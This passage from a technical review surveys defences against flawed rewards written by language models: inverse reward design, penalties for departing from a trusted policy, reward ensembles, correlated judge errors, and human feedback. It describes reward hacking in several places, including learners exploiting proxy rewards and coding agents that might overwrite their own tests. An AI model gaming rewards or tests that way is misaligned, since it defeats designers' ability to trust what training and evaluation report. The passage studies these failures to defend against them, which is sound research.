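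The list $\tilde\phi$ records what the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in training, such as six squares of dirt and no lava. The product $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ is the value that behaviour would have if $w$ were the true reward. $P(w)$ is how likely $w$ seemed beforehand, and $\beta$ sets how skilled the robot assumes the designer is. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so the formula gives more weight to candidate rewards under which the written reward was a good choice.

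Suppose the training map has a detour of six dirt squares and a short cut of four grass squares, and the designer could have written a reward for either route. The designer chose the reward that makes the robot take the detour. If the true penalty is 1 for a dirt square and 3 for a grass square, the detour's total penalty is 6 and the short cut's is 12, so the detour was the better choice. If the true penalty for grass is only 1, the short cut would have been better, with a total of 4. With $\beta = 1$ and both grass penalties equally likely beforehand, the probability that the penalty is 3 is now about 89%.

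Neither route crosses lava, so the fraction is the same whether lava's weight is −100, 0 or +100, and the probabilities of those weights don't change. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, even though that reward gives lava a weight of 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handle this uncertainty by having the robot pick the route with the best worst case. If the short way crosses three squares of lava and the long way crosses eight squares of dirt, the worst cases are −300 and −8, so the robot takes the long way. Averaging over the uncertainty would not help, because −100 and +100 average to the same 0.

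In their simulations, this also prevented a kind of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but on a new map one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. The robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target before scoring it.

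However, the robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold. The calculation is slow because it involves solving a planning problem for each alternative reward. The experiments covered only small maps and rewards that are weighted sums.

### What did the author model have in mind?

When a human designs the reward, $\tilde M$ is a guess about the environment the designer pictured. For a reward from Eureka's loop, $\tilde M$ is better documented, because the loop tested the reward in a known simulator. A first-draft reward has no such record because it hasn't been tested.

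The calculation also requires the set of rewards that the designer was choosing from, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains. Nobody can list every reward an engineer might have written, but a designer can run an author model a few hundred times and collect the reward programs it writes. The calculation would then require training a separate policy on each program, which takes a lot of compute.

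A more serious problem is that inverse reward design assumes a reward produces roughly the right behaviour in training, while many flaws in model-written rewards already do harm there. The DoorKey bonus taught a learner to walk in circles on the grid the bonus was written for, and inverse reward design would take the circling as evidence that the designer wanted it. The method is better suited to a reward that worked in training and will now be used in new conditions. It also assumes that a designer's errors follow no pattern, but an author model may make the same error every time.

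A designer can ask the author model what it has considered. *MLREF* (2026), a system for writing reward code, has the model first answer questions such as which unexpected behaviours could lead to success and how a learner could appear to make progress without ever finishing. Answering the second question might well have exposed the reward for holding a box just short of its target. But the prompt also allows behaviour that is not smooth or human-like, and success through "aggressive, unstable, or surprising interactions". A model with those instructions could list throwing the package as a route to success without flagging it as a problem. Its answers may also have little to do with the code it then writes.

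*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures uncertainty in the generated code and revises the most uncertain components first. This method could find an ambiguous instruction, but probably not a mistake the model makes the same way every time.

It may be more useful to question the designer. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021) proposes a method that looks for environments where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers wrote a separate reward for each environment, and a common reward was inferred from the set. Designers found this faster and easier than writing one reward for all the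 environments, and the results were better.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to charge the learner for behaving differently from a policy that the designer already accepts. The learner maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $J(\pi, \tilde R)$ is the return under the written reward, $D$ measures the difference from the trusted policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. For language models, $D$ is usually the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action, a penalty that can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

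Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that comparing a learner's action choices with those of a trusted policy is not enough for tasks with many steps. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A learner could make nearly the same choice as the trusted policy at each step, giving only slightly less insulin, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

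For example, suppose the trusted policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't undo, and the trained policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence at each step is only about 0.014, but after 100 steps the trusted policy has made the mistake in about 10% of runs and the trained policy in about 63%.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each state and what it does there. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which penalises behaviour that is rare under the trusted policy much more heavily. If the learner spends half its time in a state where the trusted policy spends 1%, the KL divergence is about 1.6 and $\chi^2$ is about 24. If the trusted policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, the KL divergence rises to 3.9 and $\chi^2$ to about 2,500.

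They prove a guarantee for this penalty. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the trusted policy's behaviour, and measure each reward's gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, a $\chi^2$ of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With a $\chi^2$ of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. A designer has to estimate $r$, which requires a way to judge true reward on ordinary behaviour.

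The table gives the true reward in three of their simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on action choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
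| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented disaster, but only the one on states and actions clearly improved on the trusted policy in all three cases. In the pandemic column, staying close to the trusted policy kept the learner far from a much better one. The penalty on states and actions also requires a second neural network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at its best value of $\lambda$, which a designer without the true reward could not have identified.

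The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single answer, because the answer is its only action. They differ for agents that take many steps, which are now common.

This kind of penalty doesn't depend on who wrote the reward, so it can still help when the author model and the judge share a blind spot. It does little about bad habits that the trusted policy already has. In Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, for example, the models produced the same kinds of wrong program before training. The penalty also requires a trusted policy, which a new robot may not have.

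### Requiring several rewards to agree

A designer can also have several rewards written independently and give each behaviour the lowest score it gets from any of them. Suppose three rewards score two ways of delivering the package, and only reward B checks that the robot keeps its hands on the package.

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 |
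| Throw | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6.7 | 3 |

The throw has the higher average reward, but the push has the higher minimum. Using the minimum works if only one reward penalises the flaw, but if B also ignored the hands and gave the throw an 8, the throw would win under either method. The rewards also need similar scales, because otherwise the one with the smallest numbers determines the minimum.

If each of three rewards has an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each has a 10% chance of wrongly marking down some good behaviour, at least one does so 27% of the time. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that pessimism in general can lead a learner to rule out good policies.

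There are compromises between the average and the minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers both:

$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i/\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL penalty. A large $\lambda$ gives a score close to the average, and a small $\lambda$ gives one close to the minimum. With $\lambda = 1$, the push scores 6.2 and the throw scores 4.1.

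### Why rewards from one model may fail together

All of this arithmetic relied on mistakes being independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested that assumption on ordinary programs. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 problems, and the researchers combined sets of five solutions by majority vote. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed across all sets, and 24% when one model had written all five solutions.

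Changing the prompt hardly helped, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, where a learner is likely to find an exploit. These programs were not reward functions, but reward code may have the same problem, so prompting one model in five different ways for five reward functions seems a weak safeguard.

Using different models is better, though their errors are still far from independent. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models tended to fail in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. The first study measured overlap in failed tests and the second measured identical mistakes on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear which result would apply to rewards. Human authors don't guarantee independence either. Nogueira and colleagues cite an experiment by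 Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had developed separately often failed on the same inputs.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of neural reward models reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because all the models in a group made similar errors. Groups worked better when their models were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding unbiased reward models brings the result closer to the best possible one. If the models share a bias, adding more only brings the result closer to what that bias favours.

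*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of judges. If $J$ equally noisy judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are equivalent to only $J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. With $\rho = 0.5$, even a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If three judges each give an answer 8, they may all be right, or the answer may deserve a 6 and all three may have overrated it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so a designer needs an outside check. A single check has its own errors, which look exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two checks with independent errors solve this, and Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing an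 exact verifier with a judge from outside the group.

A designer with only one neural reward model can penalise answers the model is uncertain about. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a reward model whose uncertainty grows as answers become less like its training data, and subtracted a penalty for that uncertainty from the reward. This reduced over-optimisation when they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. In their example of the problem, an answer that repeats phrases like "ensure quality and quality" scored 7.1 on an ordinary proxy and −0.9 on the stronger model that stood in for human judgement. Reward code returns a score with no estimate of uncertainty, whether the box was pushed or thrown.

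### People as the fitness function

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) replaced the fitness function, the formula that picks the winning reward, with human judgement. They argue that a designer who could write a good fitness function could write a good reward just as easily. That seems too strong for a task like opening a door, where a one-line test of success works, but fair for driving well.

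In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, either by changing one component of an earlier program or by combining parts of two. The system trains a policy on each program, then shows people pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips. They choose the better clip and tick boxes for what was good or needed work. GPT-4 receives those comments when it writes new programs.

The choices become ratings by the Elo system from chess. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected score for A is

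$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

and A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie) and $E_A$. A win between equals is worth 16 points. A policy rated 1600 that loses to one rated 1500 drops by about 20.

In each round, ten people compared 20 pairs of clips each. At the clips' stated length, that is roughly four hours of viewing between them. Training took 16 graphics chips about 50 hours per round for driving and 24 hours for the robot tasks, so seven rounds of driving would take about two weeks. Eureka needs the same amount of training, so human judgement adds fairly little to the total work.

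New evaluators then compared the best policy from each method:

| | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | | |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback helped both methods on every task. The final judges were also people watching videos, which favours human feedback, but REvolve came first on the researchers' own formulas for success too. The differences are modest. In driving, REvolve leads its automatic version by 46 points, which means it would be expected to win about 57% of comparisons. Each method also had only two runs.

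The winning driving reward was also much less reliable in heavy traffic. Policies trained with it in those conditions lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, while a human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the car's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods with equal training budgets and found that REvolve performed best on all but one group of tasks. However, the paper counts REvolve among the methods that use benchmark scores, so the result supports REvolve's way of searching, not the use of human judges.

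### When a safer reward teaches almost nothing

For a project in a Stanford University course on reinforcement learning, students tried several of these measures on rewards that GPT-4o had written. A simulated robot arm had to pick up and place an object, or slide one to a target. The students measured success, alignment (the correlation between an attempt's reward and whether it succeeded) and two signs of unsafe movement: commands that were too large and changes that were too abrupt.

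A single draft of the sliding reward had an alignment of 0.28, and the robot succeeded 14% of the time. Revising it in the style of Eureka raised alignment to 0.87 and the success rate to 64%. The students then added a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy, took the minimum of three generated rewards, or subtracted penalties for rough movement.

| Task and reward | Success | Alignment | Commands too large | Changes too abrupt |
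|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick and place** | | | | |
| Revised reward | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| KL penalty | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |
| Minimum of three | 4% | 0.97 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Movement penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |
| **Slide** | | | | |
| Revised reward | 64% | 0.87 | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| KL penalty | 58% | 0.87 | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| Minimum of three | 52% | 0.79 | 7.1% | 9.5% |
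| Movement penalties | 62% | 0.82 | 2.9% | 4.8% |

In the pick-and-place task, the minimum of three rewards produced the gentlest robot, but it hardly ever moved the object to the right place. The alignment of 0.97 means only that the rare successes scored higher than the failures, not that the reward gave the learner a way to succeed. The movement penalties did as badly at the task. They were not clearly safer either, because they almost eliminated abrupt changes but nearly quadrupled the share of commands that were too large.

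The KL penalty raised success to 93%, possibly because the reference policy had been trained on a simple reward for success and so supplied information that the generated reward lacked. But a penalty ten times as strong cut success to 17% on this task and 6% on sliding. Two simulated tasks are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a safeguard can ruin performance on one task and improve it on a similar one.

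### Which measures fit which objectives?

For reward code, the best-supported measures are human comparisons of the trained behaviour and, where a trusted policy exists, a penalty for departing from the states and actions it produces. When force matters, people comparing videos of the behaviour should also see sensor readings. Taking the minimum of several rewards makes more sense if different models or people wrote them, and a short training run should show whether the learner can still make progress. Inverse reward design is most useful later, when a robot that worked in training moves somewhere new and can stop or ask for help.

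With rubrics, much of the error comes from the judges, so it makes sense to use several judges from different model families and an outside check for errors they share. Adding judges or dropping criteria at random can't supply a missing criterion, but people who compare answers without seeing the rubric might notice what it leaves out. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also slow the drift towards long, padded answers.

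For tests, taking the minimum means that a program must pass every suite, which makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common. The model-written suites in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* rejected the correct fix 61.9% of the time. If three suites did so independently at that rate, all three would accept the correct fix only about one time in 18, so a designer should check each suite against a known solution before combining them. For agents that can edit files, a penalty on states and actions looks promising. A trusted agent would almost never overwrite its own tests, so the penalty for doing so would be very large. Laidlaw and colleagues did not try this on coding agents, and it would fail if the trusted agent already cheated.
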